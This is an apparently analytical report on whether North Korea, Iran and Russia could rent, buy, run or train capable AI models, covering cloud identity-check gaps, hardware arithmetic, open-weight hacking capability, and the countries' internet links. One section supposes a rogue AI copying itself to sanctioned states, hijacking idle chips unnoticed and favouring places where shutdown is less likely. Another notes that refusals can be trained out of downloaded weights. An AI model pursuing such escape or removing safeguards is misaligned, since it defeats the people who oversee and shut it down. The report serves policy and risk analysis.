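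North Koreans can also rent servers abroad themselves. According to the MSMT, the hacking group Andariel carries out ransomware attacks partly to pay for "virtual infrastructure", and North Koreans have used servers in the Netherlands for hacking and money laundering. Animators working secretly on foreign productions had a cloud storage server, which 38 North was able to examine because it was misconfigured. Such work normally runs on ordinary servers, so these examples don't show that North Koreans have rented accelerators.

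Money would not be much of an obstacle. IT managers expect each worker to bring in at least $10,000 a month. At $3 an hour, with 730 hours in a month, this would rent:

$10,000 ÷ ($3 × 730) ≈ 4.6 H100s

Four workers could therefore pay for 16 H100s around the clock. The 184-day training run on 1,000 H100s described earlier would cost about $13 million, less than 4% of the MSMT's lowest estimate of the workers' annual revenue. The state wants that money for weapons and other purposes, but it could still afford a large rental if it made one a priority.

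### Identity checks and their gaps

The main safeguard against such rentals is for cloud providers to check who their customers are. A provider can verify a payment card, a phone number and a company's registration, and ask for an identity document before it lets a new customer rent many GPUs. US sanctions prohibit American providers from serving North Korea, whatever the size of the order, but a provider can refuse a North Korean customer only if it can tell that the customer is North Korean.

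The workers' experience with payment companies suggests that such checks might slow them down, but that they could get around the checks with one foreigner's help. Amnokgang Technology Corporation, a North Korean IT company in Russia, repeatedly had payments blocked and accounts suspended at the payment service Payoneer. In mid-2024 a collaborator based in Vietnam opened an account for it at a US financial institution, with an Argentine as the named beneficiary.

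Comparing a customer's face with a passport doesn't keep North Korean workers out if the passport's owner is cooperating with them. The MSMT describes a Chinese citizen who let North Korean hackers and animators use his identity to create and verify accounts. The FBI has found that North Korean IT workers pay Americans to verify false identities for job applications, and those Americans could do the same for cloud accounts.

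Resellers create another gap because they can rent GPUs from a large provider and rent them out to customers whom the provider may never check. A North Korean using a front company in Southeast Asia could be two or three contracts away from the owner of the chips.

Export controls do little about small rentals. A customer renting 16 H100s would be far below the threshold of roughly 760 in the November 2026 US rule on remote access, and one using a borrowed Malaysian identity wouldn't appear to be from an embargoed country.

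Renting a thousand H100s under a false name would be much harder, because an order of that size normally involves a contract, credit checks and contact with sales staff. The provider would also have months to notice something wrong, and could switch off the servers within minutes. But if it noticed only after the training had finished, the customer might already have downloaded the model and could then run it on other machines. A 140-gigabyte model takes about three hours to download at 100 megabits a second.

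The gaps are probably widest in China, where most of the workers live and many already use borrowed Chinese identities and bank accounts. A Chinese provider with its own stock of Huawei chips is less vulnerable to US penalties than an American one. The Chinese government could enforce checks if it chose to. It sent home groups of up to a few hundred North Korean workers throughout 2024, but the MSMT says the government gave no sign of acting on information about four IT teams that year.

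## Is there enough hardware to run a dangerous AI system?

Russia has hundreds of times the hardware needed to run one of the largest open-weight models. Iran probably has enough for at least one copy, and North Korea would need to smuggle in or rent one or two servers. Training such a model is much harder. No public evidence shows that any of the three states has enough accelerators in one place to train even GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in under a year. Shipments from India may have given Russia enough, however.

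### How much memory a model needs

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 1.05 trillion parameters. The French company put the weights online on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. At one byte per parameter, they fill 1,050 gigabytes:

1,050 GB ÷ 80 GB per H100 ≈ 13.1, so at least 14 H100s

In practice an operator would use two eight-chip servers, which draw about 20 kilowatts. *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, from the documentation for vLLM, a popular program for running models, also gives 16 chips as the minimum for a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Those chips are H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

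Compressing the parameters to four bits halves the requirement to 525 gigabytes. One server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the model with only 115 gigabytes to spare. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* recommends at least eight H200s, which have more memory, for a four-bit model of similar size.

The model uses the spare memory to store numbers for every token in a conversation, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes each, that is about 70 kilobytes per token, or 18 gigabytes for a conversation of 256,000 tokens. This compressed design needs about a tenth of the usual memory, according to *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing center Discoverer. If Mistral Large 4 stored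 as much per token, two H100 servers could handle about 12 conversations of that length at once, or hundreds of short ones.

Open-weight models are getting larger. AMD puts Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3 at about 2.78 trillion parameters, and Nvidia's instructions for running it call for 32 H200s. Those would fit in four servers together drawing about 40 kilowatts, still far too little for a satellite to detect.

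### How many copies could run at once

Mistral Large 4 needs much less computation than its size suggests. It has 128 sub-networks called experts, but only four of them, plus one that is always on, process each token, so about 52 billion of its parameters are active at a time. According to Nvidia, a model of similar design running on eight H200s generates about 50 tokens a second for each user, which is faster than people read.

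The same chips can serve many users together. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H100 FP8 on MiniMax-M2.5* measured about 3,000 tokens a second per H100 on a model with 10 billion active parameters, while each user received 21. The total seems to include the text that the model read, which was eight times as long as the text it wrote. On that reading, each H100 served:

3,000 ÷ 9 ÷ 21 ≈ 16 conversations

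Mistral Large 4 does about five times as much computation per token, so 16 H100s might run 50 copies of it at once. The true number could easily be half or twice that, depending on the software and the length of the conversations.

The lower estimate for Russia, 5,000 H100-equivalents, would make about 310 sets of 16, enough to run some 15,000 copies. That would be a large workforce for a hacking unit, though a small one for a country. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, OpenAI had around 480,000 H100-equivalents just for running its models in 2025, about 24 times the upper estimate for all of Russia's AI chips.

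### Which states could run such a model

One full Delta Sprut server in Russia could hold Mistral Large 4 without compression. The chips for this are already in the country, and any large bank or ministry could probably spare them.

Whether Iran has enough hardware depends on which machines still work. The 16 V100s at Isfahan University of Technology have at most 512 gigabytes of memory, just short of what the four-bit version needs. Amirkabir University of Technology's advertising suggests it might have one full server of H200s, whose 1,128 gigabytes could hold the model even at one byte per parameter. The national AI platform could probably have run the four-bit version before the April 2026 airstrike, since ten H100s would have been enough. Iran could therefore run a few copies, but its known machines couldn't support thousands.

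The six chips that researchers have identified from North Korean papers have a total of 72 gigabytes of memory, about a seventh of the minimum. One server with eight H100s would have enough. At the $120,000 per chip that an Iranian buyer might pay, the chips would cost $960,000, which is what eight North Korean IT workers abroad earn in a year.

North Korea could also wait for smaller models to improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems from a year or less earlier. The best consumer card then had 32 gigabytes of memory, four times as much as the RTX 2070 in the North Korean papers, so the country's laboratories would still need newer cards or several old ones working together.

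### How dangerous are the models anyone can download?

The danger with the best evidence is hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. On shorter tasks, it matched closed models that were four months older. No one was defending the simulated network, so the test probably overstates what the model could do against a well-protected company.

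Its successor, GLM-5.3, has performed a task closer to a real attack. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the simulated attack. At the speeds SemiAnalysis measured, two servers with a total of 16 H100s running Mistral Large 4 would process that many in about three hours, so they could make about eight attempts of this length a day.

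Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from a few months to most of a year:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability between January and May 2026.
- For hacking, AISI's figure is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October figure is six to seven.
- The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch AI's four months into about eight.

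The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking, though probably the best open-weight model when it came out. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict when open-weight models will catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. If the lag stays under a year, however, a group in Moscow or Tehran could download a model before the end of 2027 that is as capable as the best of late 2026.

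Safeguards inside a downloaded model provide little protection. Mistral says its model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, according to news.at. But AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. The developer also can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies.

### What it would take to train one

T1's count for Russia, 18,000 A100s, gives an idea of what an entire country's stock could do. Suppose that all of them were in one hall and worked at 35% of their rated speed, a little less than the 40% assumed earlier because a larger cluster loses more time to breakdowns and communication:

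18,000 × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.35 ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

The table shows this rate applied to Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used to train four models, and the same calculation for 1,000 H100s, the upper estimate for Iran. The scores come from Epoch AI's index of general capability.

| Model | Score | Operations | 18,000 A100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026, open-weight) | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5 weeks | 6 months |
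| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 months | 2 years |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 13 months | 6 years |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 147 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 8 years | 46 years |

Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with less than an eightieth of the training computation. Epoch AI calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but the gap is too large for a moderate error to explain. A country that is years away from a training run as large as Grok 4's might still be able to train a model that is about as capable. It would also need skilled researchers and chips for experiments, which these figures don't include because they cover only the final training run.

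T1's figure of 18,000 A100s is an estimate of Russia's total across many companies and data centers, and chips in different cities can't readily train one model together. The largest Russian AI cluster with a published chip count, Yandex's Chervonenkis, has 1,592 A100s. Training a model like Kimi K2.5 on it would take 13 months, and training GPT-4 would take almost four years. Both times assume the cluster survived the drone strikes of October 2026.

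The 7,984 H100s that Shreya shipped from India to Russia in 2024 could have changed this. If one buyer put them all in one hall and connected them with fast links, that buyer could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in three months, or one like Kimi K2.5 in less than four weeks. Satellites would have a fair chance of detecting such a site, but nobody has publicly located the servers.

Mistral's experience suggests a cluster of this size is enough to produce a competitive model. According to t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026), the company trained Mistral Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia accelerators. If they were H100s, that is fewer than half as many as Shreya shipped. If they were Blackwell chips, their computing power would equal that of about 9,500 H100s, slightly more than Shreya shipped. The model scores below the best Chinese open-weight models on a general index, so a Russian developer who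 only wanted a capable model would do better to download one of those.

Russia would need something like Sber's planned supercomputer to train a model on the scale of Grok 4. The site at Balakovo could power at most about 33,000 H100s, and training such a model on that many chips would take 17 months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

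The last column of the table shows the best case for Iran, in which the country has its maximum of 1,000 H100-equivalents and keeps them all together. Iran's national platform, at the higher estimate of 150 H100-equivalents, would have taken about three and a half years to train a model like Kimi K2.5. The chips reported in North Korean papers would take over 5,000 years.

### A state with a downloaded or stolen model

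A state that downloads an open-weight model needs only the hardware described above, and each of the three could get it. A stolen closed model would probably need more, but companies don't publish the sizes of their best models. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 performs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, which suggests 50 to 300 billion active parameters. If GPT-5 had 20 times as many parameters in total, the same ratio as Mistral Large 4, the memory needed at one byte each would be:

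50 billion × 20 = 1 trillion parameters, or 13 H100s

300 billion × 20 = 6 trillion parameters, or 75 H100s

The ratio of 20 is a guess, and newer models may be larger. Even so, 75 H100s would fit in ten servers drawing about 100 kilowatts, no more than the air conditioning in a mid-sized office building might use. Russia has many times that number of chips. Iran might have to devote most of its good chips to the model, and North Korea would have to pay about $9 million at Iranian prices, a small fraction of what its hackers have stolen.

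A state would mainly be limited by how many copies of a model it could run. Iran could give a model to a small team of hackers or weapons engineers. Russia could also offer one across several agencies, but it would have to take chips from banks and technology companies that already have too few.

### A criminal group or company

A criminal group could afford the hardware most easily in Russia, which has a commercial market for GPU servers. At $3 an hour each, 16 H100s would cost about $35,000 a month to rent. Russian prices are probably higher, but ransomware gangs have often collected far more than $35,000 from a single victim. The order would also attract little attention, since a year's rental would be about 0.2% of the 17 billion rubles that customers spent on renting dedicated GPU servers in 2025.

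The group would not need its own servers if it only wanted a capable model. Mistral AI sells access to Mistral Large 4 for $2.10 per million tokens of output, so paying for access would be cheaper for most purposes. A privately run copy makes sense for customers who expect the provider to block their requests or report them. A Russian company could sell them access from a few servers. Mistral's licence prohibits offering the model as a service without permission, but a French company would have trouble enforcing it in a Russian court.

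In Iran, a private group would have to compete for the few good chips or pay triple the world price. The government also decides which companies may use the national platform. North Korea has no open market in computing, and its hackers work for the state.

### A system outside its operators' control

An AI system that copied itself to a sanctioned state would need as much memory as any other copy, and would have to pay for chips or use someone else's without being noticed. METR, an American group that tests AI models, studied the general problem, which it called "rogue replication", in 2024 and found no decisive barrier to it. METR assumed that such systems could earn money and buy computing power. Buying computing power would be harder in Iran or North Korea than almost anywhere else, because chips there are scarce and expensive.

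Hijacked chips would also be easier to miss in a large stock than in a small one. Sixteen H100s are 0.3% of the lower estimate of Russia's stock but could be half of Iran's. All the GPUs on Iran's platform were in use before the airstrike, so its engineers would soon have noticed if two servers' worth had stopped doing their work. Russian companies are short of chips too, but the country has thousands spread across many owners, so some chips are bound to be idle or badly monitored.

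The three states together have roughly 0.1% of the world's leading AI chips. An AI system seeking as much computing power as possible would find far more in the United States, China or the Gulf. It would have reason to prefer Russia only if its copies were less likely to be shut down there.

Such a system also couldn't train a more capable successor from scratch on a small amount of hardware. A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take about 33 years on 16 H100s. Fine-tuning an existing model takes hours or days, so a copy could still adapt to new tasks. It could also switch to a better open-weight model when one is released.

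## How is North Korea connected to the internet?

North Korea has one public internet operator, 1,024 IP addresses and two known land links, one to China and one to Russia. Many American universities have 65,536 addresses each. China and Russia could each close their link to North Korea, and North Korea could close both. Closing either link would take at least some North Korean websites offline, but computers on the domestic network would keep running, and North Koreans working abroad would barely be affected.

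### One operator and a separate intranet

Star Joint Venture operates North Korea's network, whose autonomous system number is AS131279. *AS131279*, a profile by the data company IPinfo, lists the network as Ryugyong-dong, the name of a Pyongyang neighbourhood. The network's addresses run from 175.45.176.0 to 175.45.179.255, in four blocks of 256. In April 2026, 17 of the addresses hosted 67 domain names, and only three answered a ping, a short test message. CAIDA, an American internet research group, lists two transit providers for the network and no customers.

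Most North Koreans never use the internet. Instead, they have access to a national intranet called Kwangmyong through smartphones, libraries and study centers. According to Recorded Future's *Despite Sanctions, North Koreans Continue to Use Foreign Technology* (2024), Kwangmyong uses only private addresses, the kind a home router gives to laptops and phones. Routers on the public internet don't carry traffic to private addresses, so nobody abroad can contact a machine on Kwangmyong directly. For messages to get through, someone inside would have to connect a machine to both networks to relay them.

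Recorded Future cites a 2022 estimate of about 20,000 internet users, or 0.1% of the population. Only a few dozen families close to the country's leader are thought to have unrestricted access, while others wait days for permission to go online for an hour. 38 North reports that some universities and organisations in Pyongyang also have connections, which the authorities monitor closely. Many computers can use one public address at the same time, so 1,024 addresses can serve thousands of people and don't limit how many machines could be behind them.

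### From dial-up to two land links

The first approved users dialled Chinese internet providers over telephone lines. In 2003, according to the encyclopedia article *Telecommunications in North Korea*, the Berlin businessman Jan Holterman and the North Korean government set up KCC Europe, which sent traffic by Intelsat satellite to servers in Germany. Star, a joint venture between the state's Post and Telecommunications Corporation and the Thai company Loxley Pacific, took over in 2009.

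North Korea Tech's *More details on Star Joint Venture* (2011) found that Star had put several North Korean websites online in less than a year and had also taken over internet service for foreign residents of Pyongyang. According to an OpenSanctions database entry, Loxley, the venture's Thai partner, claims that its investment ended in 2015 and that all its North Korean operations stopped in January 2018.

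North Korea gained a land link to the internet through China Unicom, a Chinese state-owned carrier, in 2010. It also used an Intelsat satellite for part of its traffic in 2012 and 2013, according to CircleID. After that, it depended entirely on China Unicom until the Russian carrier TransTelecom began carrying some of its traffic on 1 October 2017. TransTelecom belongs to Russia's state railway and runs its cables along the tracks, and the new connection crossed the border on a railway bridge.

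When the Russian link opened, the United States was pressing China to end all business with North Korea and was reportedly attacking North Korea's internet infrastructure, according to 38 North's *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017). The Register's *Russian telco backs up North Korea's sole Internet link* (2017) reported speculation that Pyongyang had become wary of China's leverage as its only provider. That motive is plausible, but the project may predate these tensions. The security firm Wapack Labs (2017) claimed that the TransTelecom contract dated from 2009, though no other public source seems to confirm this.

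The new route changed how some foreigners reached North Korean sites. In October 2017, a British network engineer who blogs as benjojo compared how two internet providers routed this traffic. Virgin sent it through the United States and China, while Sky sent it through Russia, which was 108 milliseconds faster.

### Which links the country uses now

In 2015, China Unicom was the only upstream network selling Star transit to the outside world, as Aben reported in *The Internet in North Korea*. In April 2026, CAIDA and IPinfo both listed two upstreams, which IPinfo names as TransTelecom and a Hong Kong company, Cenbong Int'l Holdings.

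China Unicom still carries North Korean traffic, but now indirectly. IPinfo's *AS134544* shows that Cenbong buys transit from China Unicom and from HKBN, a Hong Kong carrier. Traffic to a North Korean address on the Chinese side therefore goes through China Unicom (AS4837), then Cenbong (AS134544), then Star (AS131279). Cenbong has an address in Hong Kong's Mong Kok district. It hosts no websites and its only customer is Star, which suggests that it exists mainly to connect North Korea.

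In *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA*, Doug Madory traced two of the four blocks in March 2025 and found that one was reachable only through China and the other only through Russia. The table compares his findings with Recorded Future's *Shifting Patterns in Internet Use* (2018) and IPinfo's measurements.

| Block of 256 addresses | Recorded Future, 2018 | Madory, March 2025 | IPinfo, April 2026 |
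|---|---|---|---|
| 175.45.176.x | China | China | No route shown |
| 175.45.177.x | China | Russia | Probably Russia |
| 175.45.178.x | Russia | Not discussed | China |
| 175.45.179.x | China | Not discussed | No route shown |

The last column is based on little evidence. For the 178 block, IPinfo published one traceroute, a test that lists the routers along a path, and it reached the block through China Unicom. For the 177 block, the only evidence is one address's 44-millisecond reply to a test from Vladivostok. Still, the table shows that Star has moved blocks between the two links since 2018, when three of the four went through China.

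Traffic can switch automatically between two providers only if a network announces the same addresses to both, which Star had not done for the two blocks that Madory traced. If a block is announced over only one link and that link fails, the block goes offline until Star's engineers announce it over the other link and the other carrier accepts it.

In 2023, a problem with the Russian data link apparently took North Korea's foreign ministry, state news agency and other sites offline for 10 to 25 minutes, according to NK News' *Major North Korean websites go offline after problem with Russian data link*. A follow-up, *North Korea could cut itself off from global internet*, reports that the Chinese pathways stayed online throughout.

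One of IPinfo's measurements is odd. The address 175.45.178.141 replied to a test from Hong Kong in 6.39 milliseconds. By the latency rule described earlier, the machine can be no further away than:

6.39 ÷ 2 × 200 ≈ 640 km

North Korea is about 2,000 kilometres from Hong Kong at its nearest point, so a reply from the country would take at least 20 milliseconds. The machine that answered was therefore in southern China or close to it. It may be Star's own equipment at the Hong Kong end of the link.

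### Addresses that don't look North Korean

The country may also use addresses that belong to foreign networks. In 2018 Recorded Future listed two blocks of 256 addresses besides Star's. A Chinese carrier had assigned one under the name "KPTC", the initials of North Korea's state telecommunications company. A Russian satellite company had provided the other, which by then seemed to lead to a satellite operator in Lebanon.

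Aben had looked for such addresses in 2015 by comparing outages. On 20 August, two Chinese blocks disappeared from routing tables at almost the same time as Star's four. One was the block registered to the state telecommunications company, and the other was new to him. But the Chinese blocks had stayed up when Star's failed on 10 August, and Aben called the match "far from conclusive". He thought the satellite registration looked out of date.

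More recently, IP2Location's *Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of)* placed in North Korea 512 IP addresses belonging to the French company Orange Business Services and four belonging to Intelsat. Foreign embassies or companies could be using them. These databases can also be wrong. In 2017, benjojo noticed visitors to his site who seemed to come from Manpo, a North Korean border town. Their addresses belonged to the antivirus company Avast, and replies from them came back too quickly for the machines to be in North Korea.

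Anews' *Nearly all North Korean websites go offline for over 24 hours* (2026), citing NK News, describes a secondary network based in the Philippines that has supplemented Star's since 2023. According to this account, the Chinese and Russian carriers deliver the traffic to it, so it doesn't give North Korea a third route to the global internet.

Someone who monitors only AS131279 would miss these extra routes. A block of Chinese addresses used in Pyongyang appears in routing tables as part of a Chinese network.

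### Why both links can fail together

North Korea had a major internet outage on the morning of 7 June 2025. RNZ's *North Korea's internet hit by a major outage* (2025) quotes Junade Ali, a researcher in Britain who monitors the country's network, as saying the outage affected "all routes whether they come in via China or Russia". It lasted nine hours, according to NK News (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *North Korean 'Mass Internet Outage' Restored... "Internal Cause Likely" (Comprehensive)* reports that sites repeatedly opened briefly and failed again throughout the morning, but were stable by the afternoon.

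Ali thought the cause was probably inside the country. López's *North Korea Lost Internet Access This Weekend* explains that Martyn Williams, the North Korea specialist who had reported the Russian link in 2017, thought so too, because the Chinese and Russian connections failed together. Two carriers in different countries are unlikely to break down in the same minute, but both connect to Star.

The two links may share equipment at Star's end, which routing data can't show. BGP data shows that Star exchanges traffic with Cenbong and TransTelecom but, as Aben points out, not how many cables connect two networks or how much they can carry. The Chinese and Russian cables could run to the same building in Pyongyang and depend on the same pair of routers and the same power supply. In that case, a blown fuse, a failed software update or an order to switch off would disconnect all four blocks at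 once, even though the routing tables had shown two independent providers.

Power is a credible weak point. During a later outage, in October 2026, Park Chan-am, head of the South Korean security company Stealien, said that border routers in North Korea can lose power intermittently and produce this kind of pattern, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea’s websites go dark as Kim Jong-un death rumor fuels speculation*. However, The Straits Times' *North Korean internet was hit by DDoS cyberattack, network monitoring firm says* reports that Madory found signs that a flood of hostile traffic had caused that outage. An attack can overload shared equipment and a power failure can shut it down, so the simultaneous failure in June 2025 is good evidence of a shared weak point but weaker evidence against an attack.

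### Who could cut the country off

China could cut its link to North Korea by instructing China Unicom, or Cenbong and HKBN, which are both in Hong Kong. If Star still divides its addresses as it did in March 2025, the 176 block would go offline. That block holds most of the websites that IPinfo lists. In 2015 it also held both working name servers for .kp, North Korea's domain. Name servers translate website names into numerical addresses. If the .kp name servers are still only in that block, cutting the Chinese link would also make .kp sites on the Russian link hard to find, at least until Star moved the servers or routed the block through Russia.

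There is no public record of China using its power to cut North Korea's connection. It had the strongest reason to do so in 2017, when Washington was demanding an end to all trade with the country. Beijing voted that December to ban computer sales to North Korea but was evidently unwilling to cut the connection, since Recorded Future's data show China Unicom still carrying three of the four blocks the following year.

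**Russia** could give a similar order to TransTelecom. It has resisted pressure more clearly than China has, because it opened the link while the United States was trying to isolate North Korea. The 2023 failure of the Russian routes doesn't look political, since it lasted less than half an hour and the expert NK News consulted suggested power shortages. Since then Russia has come to rely on North Korean weapons and labourers, which gives it another reason to keep the link open.

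North Korea could disconnect itself most easily of all. Star's engineers would only have to stop announcing the four address blocks, and routers around the world would drop them within minutes. An expert told NK News in 2023 that recent routing changes might be preparation for going "fully dark". That has not happened. The network returned to the routing tables after each outage in 2025 and was still there in 2026. When the Chinese link came under threat in 2017, Pyongyang responded by adding another link.

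The United States has no direct control over either link, but it could ask Western carriers to refuse North Korean routes. A mistake in March 2025 gave a rough idea of what would happen if they agreed. Networks can publish a signed record called a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which states which network may announce a block of addresses and how finely it may divide that block. Other networks use these records to reject false announcements.

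North Korea's first ROA took effect at 09:30 UTC on 18 March. It allowed only a single announcement covering all 1,024 addresses. Star was announcing them as four blocks of 256, so its own record made all its routes invalid. Foreign carriers began discarding the routes within six minutes, starting with Arelion, a large Swedish carrier, followed by the American companies GTT and Verizon.

Madory measured the effect on the 176 block with Routeviews, which collects routing tables from networks worldwide. The number of these networks with a route to the block fell before settling at about 100. Arelion's decision alone had removed the route from almost as many. The country remained partly reachable because several carriers, including the American company Hurricane Electric, kept the routes. More than 16 hours later, North Korea published correct records and the routes recovered.

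Pressure on Western carriers could therefore make North Korean sites unreachable for many people in Europe and America, but China and Russia would still be connected to the country. Williams observed in 2017 that cutting North Korea off completely would deprive the United States of a route it was using for its own attacks on the country.

### What a cut would leave running

Some networks may still be able to reach North Korea when all four blocks disappear from the global routing tables. Aben examined test queries sent during an outage on 10 August 2015 and found that between 20% and 35% still seemed to get answers from North Korea's name servers. He suggested that a group of networks had kept a route that they didn't pass on to others, though someone could also have faked the replies. During another outage on 20 August, he found several networks that could still get through. An outage that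 looks total to observers in Europe could leave a private connection to a Chinese network intact.

The domestic network, Kwangmyong, runs on the country's own fiber and doesn't depend on the foreign links. 38 North describes electronic payments, shopping apps, online libraries and university courses that use Kwangmyong or the mobile network. Any AI service on Kwangmyong would also keep working if the foreign links were cut.

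Cutting North Korea's internet connection would also not remove a model that someone had already downloaded. The four-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would take about 12 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. A courier could still bring later models across the Chinese border on a portable disk.

Many people who use the internet on North Korea's behalf are abroad. Most of its IT workers live in China and connect through Chinese providers. Recorded Future concluded in 2018, from patterns of online activity, that North Koreans were also living in India, Nepal, Bangladesh, Thailand, Indonesia, Kenya and Mozambique. Its later study found that visits to North Korean news sites from Africa fell noticeably in late 2023, around the time North Korea closed embassies there. If the sites went offline, staff in the remaining embassies would lose their news from home but could still use the rest of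 the internet.

A cut at the border would most affect people who work from inside North Korea. Between January 2023 and March 2024, Recorded Future saw 31 North Korean addresses communicating with 35 virtual private networks and similar services, which pass a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. A foreign company that blocks all 1,024 of Star's addresses would not recognise these users, but a cut at the border would stop them. It would probably stop the 450 to 1,200 IT workers whom foreign governments counted inside the country, unless they had another connection or the state moved them to China.

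## How are Iran and Russia connected to the internet?

Iran sends almost all its international traffic through one state-owned company, while Russia has five large carriers and thousands of smaller networks. Both governments can block most foreign traffic while leaving chosen connections open. Iran did this for 88 days in 2026, and a data center favoured by the state could probably have stayed online throughout.

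### Iran's gateways

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes two international gateways in Iran. The Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences (IPM) set up the country's first internet connection in the 1990s and still serves mainly universities. The Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), which belongs to the communications ministry, now carries most traffic into and out of Iran. The two have separate international connections, but the government censors both.

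TIC is a single company but has many cables. Slides TIC presented in 2014 list 22 border gateways: five on the southern coast, five on the Iraqi border, and two each on the borders with Turkey, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Turkmenistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan. The sea cables in the slides include Falcon and GBI, which also serve the Arab Gulf states. TIC planned to reach a total capacity of about 14.5 terabits a second within five years, but it is unclear whether it did.

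One of the main land routes, the Europe Persia Express Gateway, runs from Germany through Russia, Azerbaijan and Iran to Oman. TIC gives its initial capacity as 540 gigabits a second and its designed capacity as 3.2 terabits. Iran also carries other countries' traffic, including 200 gigabits a second between Iraq and Armenia, according to Public Radio of Armenia's *Iran provides Iraq-Armenia bandwidth transit*. Developing Telecoms' *TIC and Omantel to develop Iran-Oman data transit corridor* reports that a newer agreement would raise capacity between Iran and Oman to 4.5 gigabits a second. That figure is implausibly small for a national route and may be a misprint for terabits.

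IP2Location's *AS49666 Telecommunication Infrastructure Company* lists 15 foreign networks that supplied TIC in June 2026. They include the American companies GTT and Hurricane Electric, France's Orange, Italy's Sparkle, Russia's Rostelecom, Azerbaijan's Delta Telecom, Turkey's Superonline and Hong Kong's PCCW Global, so no single foreign carrier could disconnect Iran. If all the Western carriers left, Iran could still buy transit from carriers in Russia, Azerbaijan, Turkey and Hong Kong.

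Networks inside Iran have few independent places to connect with each other. Internet Society's *Iran (Islamic Republic of)* (2026) counts one internet exchange, a site where many networks connect directly and swap traffic. The exchange has three members, though these figures rely on a database that operators fill in voluntarily.

### Russia's carriers and borders

Russia has 32 internet exchanges and about 5,000 active networks, 74% of which connect through an exchange, according to the Internet Society's *Russian Federation* (2025). Scans by IPinfo (2026) found 488 Iranian networks in a normal week.

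The largest Russian carriers are Rostelecom, a state company; TransTelecom, which also carries North Korean traffic; and the mobile operators MTS, MegaFon and Vimpelcom. Their cables cross Russia's borders with Finland, the Baltic states, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Mongolia and China, among others. Two sea cables to Japan opened in 2008, one belonging to Rostelecom and Japan's KDDI and the other to TransTelecom and Japan's NTT.

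Several of Russia's neighbours depend on its carriers. Madory (2022), in *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia*, notes that TransTelecom and Vimpelcom sell transit in Central Asia and Mongolia, and that Rostelecom's foreign connections also matter to Iran, Azerbaijan and Belarus. A government that cut off Russia's carriers would also harm countries it did not mean to target.

Russia's links to China were long less direct than the map suggests. Some traffic from the Russian Far East to Chinese services went through Europe until MegaFon and China Telecom opened a channel from Khabarovsk to Hong Kong in June 2026, www1.ru's *Closer to China, further from Europe* (2026) reports. MegaFon claims that response times for some services fell by more than two thirds. The distances make this plausible:

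Via Moscow and Frankfurt: about 17,300 km, or at least 173 milliseconds for a round trip

Direct: about 3,500 km, or at least 35 milliseconds

In March 2022 two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, announced limits on their Russian business. Cogent gave its Russian customers a day's notice that it would disconnect them. TransTelecom and Vimpelcom lost Cogent's service at 17:05 UTC on 4 March, five minutes after the deadline, but Rostelecom and MegaFon were still using it three days later. Lumen, then the top foreign supplier of internet transit to Russia, at first stopped only new sales and later ended its service too.

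Russia stayed connected to the global internet. ThousandEyes (2022) found that on 8 March Rostelecom was still exchanging traffic with Cogent, Lumen and the Swedish carrier Arelion at sites outside Russia. A Russian carrier with its own cable to a foreign exchange can hand over traffic there, so a Western carrier can close its Russian business and still receive Russian data. *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (2022) found that the number of Russian address blocks in routing tables had increased.

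Both findings date from 2022, and some effects could have come later. CircleID's *How is Russia connected to the wider internet* (2022) notes that transit contracts usually last a year, so a carrier could leave by not renewing. Between 1 February and 19 March 2022, Cogent lost eight links to Russian networks and gained none, Lumen lost seven and gained two, and Arelion lost 13 and gained six.

Arelion later said it had stopped all new sales in Russia when the war began, but it kept 15 connection points there. According to Inside Telecom's *Arelion rammet av sanksjoner fra USA*, the United States cut off the company's access to American network equipment because of this presence. The sanctions did not take the Russian connection points offline.

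### How each state controls traffic

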